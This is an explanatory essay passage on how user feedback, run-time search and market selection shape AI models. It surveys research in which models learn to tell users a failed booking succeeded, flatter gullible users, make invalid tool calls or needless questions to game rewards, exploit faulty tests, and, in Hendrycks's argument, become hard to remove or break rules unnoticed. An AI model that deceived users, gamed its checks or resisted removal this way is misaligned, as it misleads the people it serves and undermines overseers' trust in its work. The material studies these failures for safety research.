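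These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 users returned to the plain chatbot on day 30, about 13 would return to the best version. The margins of error for the return figures are about 4.5 percentage points.

The middle row is surprising. Choosing replies based on whether users would ask for a different one hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised the number of people who came back a month later about twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking. Whether a user asks for a different reply is usually clear within seconds, and no scoring model learned from data on who came back. Feedback that arrives quickly can therefore change what people do a month later, although in this case the replies may simply have been less annoying.

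Chai's method never changed the chatbot's weights, so a rule about rewards in the chatbot's training would not have applied to it. A choice among four replies conveys at most two bits of information, but the app made that choice at every turn of every conversation. The researchers also ran an outer loop by hand, repeatedly trying new scoring models and running the longer retention test only on those that beat the previous record for conversation length.

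The paper by Irvine and colleagues is a rough draft that still has the letter X in place of some results. They claim in the summary that conversations became up to 70% longer and that this led to the gain in retention, but the version with the 30.3% gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. They also measured only engagement, so the results can't show whether people were better or worse off for coming back.

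### Singling out the users who can be influenced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains directly on ratings from users who can be misled. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones.

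In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, the user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acted on the advice and gave further ratings. The researchers made the harmful choice feel good to the simulated user, which they admit is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the risks. A third setting rewarded agreement with the user's political opinions, however extreme.

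The most important result came from the fourth setting, in which users described a problem such as gambling or drinking to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. The researchers divided the users into gullible ones, who gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged the habit, and independent ones, who didn't. When only 2% of users were gullible, the model still learned to identify them from their background notes and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

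An average rating would hide such behaviour. Suppose 1,000 users rate a model that gives everyone sensible advice, and all approve except 20 who wanted encouragement. Its approval rate is 98%. A model that encourages those 20 and still gives everyone else sensible advice would reach 100%, and would look slightly better in an A/B test. Williams and colleagues found that public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the behaviour too. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model's scores didn't differ from the original's.

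Each conversation had a single reply, which the simulated users rated at once without seeing any consequences. Their ratings count as approval because a different result would not have changed them. A ban on outcome rewards would therefore allow this training unless it also specified who may act as a supervisor. Users are worse placed than hired raters in one respect, because a chatbot with a memory may have a lot of information about its user, while a model usually has none about a hired rater.

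The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on public tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. The researchers also had a stronger model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it taught the model to talk the user out of the trip instead of lying about the ticket, which is harder for a judge to recognise as manipulation.

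The researchers found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they used no real users and designed the settings so that bad advice would earn reward. The study shows how such training can go wrong if some people reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how many people do. The researchers also tried giving credit over as many as ten exchanges to see whether longer horizons made manipulation worse. Training became unstable and the harm didn't clearly increase, so the result was inconclusive.

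### Real-time reinforcement learning

Simulated users made that study possible but are also its main limitation. Cursor, a code-editor company, now trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' interactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor puts a checkpoint into the product, collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new checkpoint for serious faults. It then releases that checkpoint and starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours, which would in principle allow about 1,750 releases a year.

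Cursor had used the method before on Tab, its model for completing code as a programmer types. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the reward for Tab came from whether users accepted or rejected each suggestion, across more than 400 million requests a day. Accepting a suggestion mostly shows approval. Composer's feedback also includes an outcome, whether an edit stays in the user's project, because people remove edits that turn out not to work. In an A/B test of one version, the share of its edits that stayed rose by 2.28%, and the share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up fell by 3.13%.

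The company prefers live data partly because simulated programming tasks leave out the person who directs the work. Another reason is that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks it wouldn't use in the product, according to the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Composer also learned to game its reward in live training. At first, Cursor threw away any attempt in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A real attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the zero it gets for an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

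The second, less obvious trick Composer learned was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A good programmer also asks questions when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile for Composer to stop asking. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

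Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, while users who need working code complain, and each complaint helps the company fix the reward. Reward hacking also occurs in training on simulated tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many of these tasks as it used for Composer 2 and ran into unexpected reward hacking.

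The argument holds for tricks that users notice. A broken tool call or a needless question annoys people immediately. But a patch that passes only because it loosened a test may stay in a project for months, and the measure would count it as a success. Similarly, users of the booking assistant were happy because they hadn't yet found out about the problem.

Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects the delay to grow as the model works on longer tasks alone, and it looks forward to the clearer information it would get from users rating a finished result instead of one edit. The change would also matter under a restriction on outcome rewards, because the feedback would go from a mixture of approval and outcomes to outcomes alone.

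### Feedback after the consequences

Some evidence supports Cursor, because waiting for consequences can make a model more honest. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on two kinds of feedback from simulated customers. The assistant knew the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Some customers rated the assistant as soon as the conversation ended. Others first decided what to buy, learned whether the product had what they wanted, and then rated the assistant. The researchers call the second kind hindsight feedback.

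They scored each purchase by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks a required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if a customer needs an 8K television and the two that qualify cost $1,000 and $1,250, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.8.

When customers rated the assistant immediately, their satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two of the televisions on offer had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and value both rose, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The pattern was similar for advice about restaurants and university courses. Hindsight feedback also did better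 on both measures in a study with human participants.

Liang and colleagues explain this by noting that an immediate rating reflects the value the customer expects, given what the customer believes at the time. If the assistant's claims leave a customer 90% sure that a $1,000 television has 8K, the purchase seems worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the television has only 4K, the purchase is actually worth −1. The assistant can raise the expected value just by changing what the customer believes, but this doesn't affect the actual value, because a separate model simulates what happens after the purchase without using the assistant's claims. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant gains nothing by adding to them.

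Although the researchers trained the assistants only on shopping, the effect on truthfulness also carried over to unrelated questions. The assistants trained with hindsight did better on public tests of truthfulness and hallucination, while those trained on immediate ratings did worse than before training.

### The objection from MONA

Farquhar and colleagues answer this work directly. They accept that sycophancy is a real problem and that MONA, their method of short-horizon training on approval, can't solve it, because a flattering answer is a one-step hack. But they think hindsight feedback solves this problem and creates a worse one. In their loan experiment, the agent learned to signal nationality through its tone when its summaries were scored by how a frozen model's decisions turned out. They would keep feedback based on foresight and use other methods, such as AI assistance for supervisors,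 to catch flattery.

The two experiments differ more in what counted as a good result than in when the feedback came. Liang's assistant can still steer customers, since they choose a product after reading its advice. That steering is harmless in the shopping task, because the assistant can gain only by leading people to products that meet their needs. In the loan task, the data rewarded decisions that followed nationality, so steering the decision did harm. Hindsight feedback removes the incentive to mislead people about a result, but not the incentive to push them towards whatever result the developer measures.

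Outside a simulation, nobody has a table of what each customer needed. A company that adopts hindsight feedback will probably ask people how satisfied they are after a week, or count how many return, and someone who has become dependent on the assistant may both report satisfaction and keep returning. The method is therefore most attractive where the result is easy to check and hard to influence, such as whether a ticket exists, and riskiest where the result is the user's own state of mind.

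A compromise would limit how far ahead training uses actual rewards. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of their method that trains on the actual rewards from the next *M* steps and a supervisor's approval for everything later. Rewards beyond the limit have no direct influence, though they warn that the effects of choosing *M* above one are hard to predict. For the booking assistant, such a rule could delay the rating until the user has checked for a ticket but exclude whether the user comes back next month.

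### Using reactions to find faults

A company can also learn from users without rewarding a model for pleasing them. OpenAI has AI models read past conversations, if the users' settings allow it, and look for people whose mood got worse (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). The models then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood got worse as in other conversations.

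Some faults would have been hard to find any other way. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear how much. ChatGPT wrote a macro that removed entire rows, and the user lost the data. The request and the code might have looked fine to a supervisor, and the user might have given the answer a thumbs-up before running it. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising for hours to deliver work it could not do in the background.

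Sheahan stresses that OpenAI uses users' mood to find conversations to inspect and does not train the model to improve it. Under view three, the method is acceptable even though the complaint about the macro is plainly an outcome, because somebody still has to decide what was wrong and what to change. It would stop being acceptable if the company kept whichever versions produced the fewest unhappy conversations, because a model can reduce that number by flattering people.

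The search also starts from users who became unhappy. It sometimes reveals problems they hadn't noticed, but it is unlikely to find cases like the gullible users in the therapy experiment, who were pleased with advice that harmed them. To find those cases, a company would also have to inspect a random sample of conversations with satisfied users.

### Testing for long-range influence

The evidence so far shows that quick feedback can teach a model to flatter and deceive, and that using it to choose replies can change how many people return a month later. Neither finding shows that quick feedback makes a model change its users so that they are easier to please later. Observing heavy users can't settle this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and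 social outcomes on average. The chatbot may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

A first test could repeat the experiments by Williams and colleagues, again with simulated users, but with a more stable training method and with credit given over one, two, ten and thirty exchanges. The users and ratings would stay the same. If manipulation increased only with this horizon, limiting the horizon would be worthwhile. If manipulation was just as common with a horizon of one exchange, the limit would matter less than who gives the ratings.

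The second test needs volunteers and a harmless subject, such as choosing software. Researchers would train two groups of ten copies of the same assistant on immediate ratings for eight weeks, with 10,000 users in each group. Every week they would replace the worst-rated copies with duplicates of the best-rated ones, as a company does when it chooses between versions. In the first group, each copy would keep the same users. In the second, each user would move to a random copy every day, as in Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, so a copy would gain little from making its users easier to please. A third group of users would get an assistant trained on experts' approval.

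Afterwards, everyone would use the same neutral assistant for a month, and the researchers would count how many people accepted a recommendation that contradicted their stated needs. Suppose 20% of those who had used the expert-trained assistant did so. If the figure was 30% in both of the other groups, quick feedback would have a lasting effect, but only as a by-product of flattery. If it was 30% for people who had kept the same copy and 21% for people who had switched between copies, the copies would have been gaining from their earlier influence, as view one predicts. Figures near 20% in all three groups would suggest that the effects of short feedback loops don't last, at least when the loops run for eight weeks.

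The researchers would have to analyze vulnerable people separately. If 2% of users can be influenced, each group of 10,000 contains 200 of them. A rise from 20% to 30% among those 200 raises the group's average by 0.2 percentage points, well within the standard error of about 0.6 points for a comparison between two groups. Among the 200 alone, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 10-point rise would probably be detectable. The researchers would need to identify these people with a questionnaire before training starts, and preferably recruit more of them.

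## Search at run time and training on its successes

When the coding assistant picks the best of twenty patches for a user, its weights stay the same. But the company also trains the next version to imitate the patches that passed, so the search results affect that version's weights.

### What a search leaves behind

Best-of-*n* scores only complete answers, using a scorer such as a set of tests or a model trained to judge quality. Tree search also scores unfinished attempts. It might try three first edits, explore several ways to continue from each, and spend more effort on the edit whose continuations pass the most tests. An early step therefore gets credit for what it leads to, the kind of credit that one-step approval withholds in training.

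AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is an evolutionary search for computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it maintains a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs that rank near the top return to the database used for the next round. Each round can build on the last, although the language model never changes.

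Automatic prompt optimisation improves the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. A program proposes new wordings, runs the model with each one on a set of tasks and keeps the wording that scores best.

| Method | What the search optimises | What persists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | One complete answer | The answer, and its effects once somebody uses it |
| Tree search | A sequence of steps | The finished work, plus any real actions taken while exploring |
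| Evolutionary program search | A program, over many rounds | The best program and the database of earlier ones |
| Prompt optimisation | The model's instructions | The instructions, which affect every later request |

The program that a search leaves behind can matter a great deal. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling among AlphaEvolve's applications, and a scheduling program can run for years after the search ends. But a person can read such a program before using it, which nobody can yet do in the same way for a habit stored in a model's weights.

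People also adjust the search according to its results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and scoring methods that led to valid solutions. The company's engineers do similar work when they revise a training environment, but the experts' revisions changed a scoring program rather than a model.

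### Fifty tries at a faulty test

Suppose a project contains a faulty test, and the assistant exploits it in 2% of its attempts. If the assistant makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If the bug is too hard for the assistant to fix honestly, only exploits pass, so a search that uses the test as its scorer will select an exploit whenever there is one. The user then receives an exploit 64% of the time. The figure would be 2% with one attempt, 10% with 5, and 98% with 200.

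The search picks exploits less often when some attempts succeed honestly. Suppose another 10% of attempts fix the bug properly, and the search picks at random among those that pass. It will almost always find a passing attempt, and its pick will be an exploit 2 times in 12, or 17% of the time. More attempts can't raise that figure, because a pass-or-fail test gives exploits and honest fixes the same score. A scorer with finer grades might rank exploits higher. If exploits pass all 40 of a project's tests and honest fixes usually fail one, the search will usually pick an exploit whenever it finds one, and the figure will rise back towards 64%.

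Companies have the most reason to use search on hard tasks, where a single attempt rarely works. Exploits also make up the largest share of successes on these tasks.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

A scorer can also be roughly right for most answers and wrong about the few that it scores highest. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how the true quality of the chosen answer changes as the number of candidates grows. A simple case shows the pattern. Rank all possible answers by score from 0 to 1, and suppose that an answer's true value equals its rank, except that the top 5% are exploits worth nothing. The best of *n* then has an average true value of

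*n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

The first factor grows as the search finds better answers, and the second shrinks as it finds more exploits.

| Number of candidates | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Somebody who watched only the score would see steady progress and would never stop at four.

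Khalaf and colleagues argue that true quality has at most one turning point as *n* grows, so a developer can look for the peak and stop there. This is right if quality changes direction only once as the score rises, as in the example. If quality rises, falls and rises again with the score, there can be two turning points as *n* grows. Their method for finding the peak needs a sample of answers with true scores, which might come from a more expensive judge.

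They also tested a gentler kind of selection, which favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. In a simulation with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the scorer misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, the gentler method gave answers whose true value was about 10% higher than that of plain best-of-*n*. In a second experiment, they trained small scoring models on the preferences of a better one. Some of these produced the same rise and fall. When a scoring model always disagreed with the better one, it was best not to select at all.

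In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on school mathematics problems. They drew 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and chose among them with four scoring models of different sizes. Whether this very large search helped or harmed accuracy depended on the scorer. Compared with taking a single answer, accuracy fell by 5.6% with the smallest scorer (1.4 billion parameters) and rose by 13.1% with the largest (7 billion).

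Their theory explains why it is hard to choose the right number. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the gap between the chosen answer and a good one is at most

*C*/*N* + ε√*N*,

where *N* is the number of candidates, *C* is larger when the model seldom produces good answers, and ε is the scorer's typical error. A larger *N* makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Huang and colleagues propose a method that limits trust in very high scores separately from the number of candidates. With the smallest scorer, it turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With the largest, it did no better than plain best-of-*n*.

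### Reward hacking within a context

Best-of-*n* draws its candidates independently. In other searches, the model receives feedback on its last attempt and revises its work, so it can adapt to the scorer even though its weights are fixed. Researchers call the result in-context reward hacking. The context is the text the model processes, including its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of a model revised college application essays, and another copy scored them and suggested changes. After five rounds with GPT-3.5, the judge's scores were well above those of human readers, who thought the last revision had made the essays worse. A third copy, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier discussion, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation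 therefore came from the loop, not simply from using a model as the judge. It largely disappeared when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier discussion, and GPT-4 was less prone to it.

Pan and colleagues describe another study from the same year, in which a model rewrote tweets to make them more engaging and the tweets became more toxic. Nobody had asked for toxicity or rewarded it directly. This study used simulated readers, and both studies used models that are now several generations old.

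Newer models have a related weakness. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on programming problems in which the expected outputs of two tests had been swapped, so that no correct program could pass either one. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. It could revise the program up to eight times but could not edit the tests. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising than on their first attempt. GPT-5 often changed its program to suit a wrong test and changed it back when it saw a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse, although its revisions helped when all the tests were correct.

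Few of the failures looked like deliberate cheating. For most of the models, the most common failure was concluding that they had misunderstood the problem and writing a program that solved a different one. An engineer reading the final program might take it for an innocent misreading.

Training on outcomes made this worse. Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 by rewarding each new program for the share of correct hidden tests it passed. The final stage of training had a horizon of one revision. On the problems with swapped tests, the number of hacks that a judging model identified rose from 229 to 855. When the researchers added wrong feedback to the training examples while still rewarding correct programs, the number fell to 85. These are counts of individual revisions, so a model that keeps changing its answer adds many to the total. Still, the model learned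 to rely too much on test results despite the short horizon, and this caused problems only later, when the model worked through a feedback loop.

### How successes return to the weights

In rejection sampling, a developer generates many attempts, discards the failures and trains a model to imitate the rest. Expert iteration repeats this, with the newly trained model producing the next batch. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another model, called the teacher. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) groups several well-known methods as training on successful examples, which may come from the model itself or from another model.

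The usual argument for treating this as something other than reinforcement learning is that no attempt ever earns a reward. The mathematics doesn't support the distinction. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model produces attempt *y*, and let *R*(*y*) be 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The average reward is the sum of π(*y*)*R*(*y*) over all possible attempts. A policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction that raises this average fastest. Since the gradient of π(*y*) equals π(*y*) times the gradient of log π(*y*), the developer can estimate that direction from *N* sampled attempts as

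(1/*N*) Σ *R*(*y*ᵢ) ∇log π(*y*ᵢ).

Every failed attempt contributes zero. If *N*₊ attempts passed, what remains is

(*N*₊/*N*) × (the average of ∇log π(*y*ᵢ) over the attempts that passed).

Imitation training raises the log-probability of its examples, so imitating the successes also moves the weights in the direction of the average in brackets. If 12 of 100 attempts pass, the two updates differ only by a factor of 0.12, which a different step size can cancel. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives this proof, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) finds the same form in a simplified version of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

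The match is exact only while the attempts come from the current model. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) explains that a model trained for many steps on the same stored successes moves towards a fixed target, which is the old model's behaviour restricted to the attempts that passed. In the example where 2% of attempts were exploits and 10% were honest fixes, a model that reached this target would exploit the test in 17% of its single attempts. Filtering again wouldn't raise the figure, because every attempt would now pass. Turning off the search wouldn't remove the exploit, because the model would now produce it without searching.

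Filtering also lengthens the horizon. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) keeps a recorded attempt only if its final program meets a strict criterion, then trains the model to predict every action in the attempt. Suppose the coding assistant lists a neighbouring folder at step 3 and passes the tests at step 40. Training on the whole attempt reinforces step 3 because of a result 37 steps later. Even if a company had spent months on approval rewards with a horizon of one step, a single round of filtering could undo that restriction.

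This channel also involves a lot of selection. Sorting 100,000 attempts into passes and failures can convey up to 100,000 bits, compared with about five for choosing one of forty checkpoints. View two is therefore little reassurance here.

The company can't use its existing records to remove the exploits before training, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic checkers. If two patches both pass and one is an exploit, the company can't tell which from the test results. It would need new information, such as a second set of tests or a person to read the patches.

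Distillation makes the outcome rewards harder to see. Suppose a supplier spends months rewarding a model for passing tests, and a company trains its assistant on 50,000 of that model's attempts before starting to use approval rewards. The assistant never receives an outcome reward, and the company may not even have filtered the attempts. But the assistant still learns to reproduce a way of working that came from outcome rewards.

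### Correct answers, but more hacking

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 experiment, suggests that even if the company could filter out every exploit, that might not be enough. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming tasks, each with one wrong test, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the wrong ones. The model wrote such special cases in 28% of its attempts. To collect only honest solutions, the researchers chose among ten attempts at each task, removed any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples.

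Training the model on these examples with the instruction still in place made it hack less, as one would expect. Training it on the same examples with the instruction removed made it hack more than the original model did on new tasks of the same kind, even though every example ended in an honest solution.

The reasoning in the examples is the most likely explanation. About half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered writing a special case to get around the wrong expectations, then wrote the correct function anyway. Training on the examples with the instruction removed taught the model to reason about passing tests when nobody had asked it to, which sometimes led to a hack.

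The same examples also made a larger model, GPT-4o, hack more. They reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but leaving the instruction in the examples reduced it more. So a teacher can pass on a tendency through attempts that don't show it, though the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the student.

The evidence comes from only one kind of task and a small set of examples, and the researchers did not try training on the code without the reasoning. They also say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The result depends on removing the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering by correct outcomes usually fails.

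Still, a company could easily remove an instruction in this way. One reader of the experiment pointed out that developers already collect answers with a carefully written prompt and then train the model to give similar answers without it. Suppose prompt optimisation finds that "make sure every test passes" raises the assistant's score. The company uses that wording to collect successful attempts, then drops it from the training data to save space. Training then builds into the weights an instruction that somebody could have read and deleted. The method can also work in the other direction. Azarbal, who ran the experiment, has since described collecting answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training on them under prompts that tolerate it.

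### The case for leaving the weights alone

If the company searches at run time but never trains on the results, it can keep all twenty patches, see which tests each one passed, and have somebody read the winner before it reaches the project. It can also limit the number of candidates or stop the assistant after two revisions. If it goes back to one attempt per request, the rate of exploits immediately returns to 2%. Once training has put a habit into the weights, the company has to retrain the model or go back to an old version to undo it.

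Each of these advantages has a limit. Inspection has to improve a lot to keep up with a large search. In the example where only exploits pass, a reviewer who catches 90% of them would let one through on 0.2% of requests with a single attempt per request, and on 6.4% with fifty. A cap works only if the company knows where to set it, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know when more candidates start to hurt, especially for each separate request. Switching off the search doesn't remove a patch already in a customer's project or restore the wording of a prompt that the search replaced.

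Keeping run-time search separate from training is also expensive. Writing twenty patches costs about twenty times as much as writing one, but if the company trains the assistant to imitate the winning patches, it can get much of the benefit from a single attempt. Huang and colleagues note that developers of leading models already use best-of-*n* widely in post-training, which means that much of this search already happens during training. A company that wanted the advantages of fixed weights would have to keep its search results out of its training data, including data it buys from others, for as long as the product lasted.

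### Switching the search off again

An experiment could show how much of the exploiting survives once training has taken over from search. Researchers would start with one assistant trained only on approval and plant a faulty test in a tenth of 2,000 practice projects. They would use best-of-50 to collect attempts, and then make five versions of the assistant:

- one that never trains on the attempts;
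- one that imitates attempts picked at random, passing or not;
- one that imitates every step of the attempts that passed;
- one that imitates only the final patches from those attempts;
- one that imitates every step of the attempts that also passed a second, correct set of tests.

After three rounds, each version would make one attempt at each of 1,000 new bugs in projects with faulty tests. The first version would still exploit the tests about 2% of the time, because its weights haven't changed. If the third version's rate rose to 15% and the fifth's stayed near 2%, the faulty filter would be the cause, and better tests would solve most of the problem. If the fifth's rate rose to 8%, a correct filter would not be enough to prevent the increase. Comparing the third version with the fourth would show how much of the increase comes from the steps and how much from the patches.

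A thousand attempts would be enough to tell a 2% rate from a 5% rate, but training runs vary, so the researchers should repeat the whole procedure at least five times. They should also count how often each version lists neighbouring folders in its first few steps. If this became more common in the third version but not in the second, filtering would have restored the long horizon that approval training had removed.

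The same setup could test distillation. The researchers would train a teacher on whether tests passed, use the second set of tests to remove every exploit from its attempts, and train two students on what was left, one built on the teacher's base model and one on a different model. If both students exploited faulty tests more often than before, a company couldn't make an outcome-trained teacher safe by checking its answers. If neither did, the company could use such a teacher as long as it had a test the teacher had never learned to exploit.

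## Commercial selection across model generations

A year after launch, the company in the coding example could afford to build a successor to only one of its two assistants, and it chose the one that earned more. Commercial selection consists of many such decisions, by customers about what to buy and by developers about what to build next. Each decision favours whatever made a product sell, including habits that no supervisor approved. People disagree about whether these decisions together push models in any particular direction.

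### Three conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three.

He also relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *z* be a product's level of the trait, *w* the number of successors that developers build on it, and Δ*z* the average difference between those successors and the product. The change in the average is

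[Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] / *w̄*,

where Cov is the covariance, E is an average over all products and *w̄* is the average number of successors. The first term measures selection. The second covers every change between a product and its successors, including changes that engineers make on purpose.

Suppose ten coding assistants are on the market. Five take 20% of risky steps without asking permission, and the other five take 40%. The bolder five sell better and average 1.2 successors each, against 0.8 for the cautious five. If successors behave like their predecessors, the average rate of risky steps taken without permission rises from 30% to 32%. But if engineers also lower the rate by 5 percentage points in every new model, the average falls to 27%. A trait can therefore become less common even while selection favours it, if design changes outweigh the effect of selection.

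### What one model passes to the next

The simplest kind of inheritance is building the next product on the same weights. Hendrycks points out that models trained from scratch also inherit from earlier models, because developers reuse successful designs, datasets and training environments.

Suppose the company builds its next coding assistant from a new base model but trains it on thousands of patches that the old assistant wrote. The same scoring model, which learned from programmers' scores of the old assistant, supplies the approval. The engineers also judge the new assistant by what they are used to. If the old assistant listed neighbouring folders, the patches may come with records of it doing so, the scoring model may not mark it down, and the engineers may see it as normal. Cleaning up the patches would then remove only one of the ways the habit could return.

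A model's outputs can also pass on a trait to a model trained on them, even when nobody can see the trait in the outputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it sometimes became obsessed with cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and other researchers found it in a small open model.

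Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two models came from different base models. A hidden trait could therefore pass more easily between a company's own models than to a rival's model trained on their outputs. The effect may also depend on the training method. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

### Gwern on tools and agents

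Gwern's classic essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that markets will favour AI agents, which carry out actions themselves, over AI tools. It replies to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed building AI systems as tools. A tool in his sense works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

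One reason is that people are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can't make the whole process more than twice as fast. Suppose the coding assistant takes 10 seconds to work out each step and a person takes another 10 to approve it. Making the assistant ten times faster cuts the total from 20 seconds to 11, and removing the person as well cuts it to 1. The better the model becomes, the more a company gains by taking people out of the process.

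People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes chess competitions in which people play with help from programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, more and more wins came from exploiting the human players' mistakes.

Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each and which experiment to run next. An agent can also choose not to act when acting doesn't help, so he thinks that with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but he expects the pressure to adopt agents to remain.

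Developers now sell agents, as he predicted. But his argument is about what a product may do, and a restriction on reward type limits only how the product is trained. The company could train its assistant only on approval and still sell it as an agent that works unsupervised. Many systems also fall between one that only gives advice and one that can do anything. Trading firms, for instance, let their programs act very quickly but tightly limit what those programs can do.

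Gwern's argument is a problem for the restriction mainly if approval training produces worse agents. A company that follows the restriction would then lose customers to rivals that don't, and would have a reason to drop the restriction. Competition would select among training policies directly, without an indirect channel. A law that applied to every competitor would remove much of this pressure.

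### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Hendrycks makes a broader claim, that competition will favour selfish AI systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends to. Suppose a business uses two systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that staff have come to depend on. The business is more likely to keep the second, so being hard to remove helps a system survive even if it never tried to make itself hard to remove.

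He also expects weaker rules to be an advantage. A system that breaks the law only when nobody will notice has more options than one that never breaks it. Even if it rarely breaks the law, it gets better results when it does. Companies see those results and may copy the system without knowing how it got them.

People decide which AI systems to build, but Hendrycks argues that competition limits their ability to choose safe ones. If developers choose traits that keep them competitive, he sees little point in distinguishing their choices from natural selection. Someone who thinks selection will be weak would have to show that AI systems adapt slowly, that there are few different systems and that there is little competition.

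This test is useful, but it measures how strong selection is, not which traits it favors. Strong selection for asking permission, for example, would make assistants more cautious. Hendrycks's argument therefore also needs evidence that customers reward selfish traits, or at least don't punish them.

### Evolution or breeding

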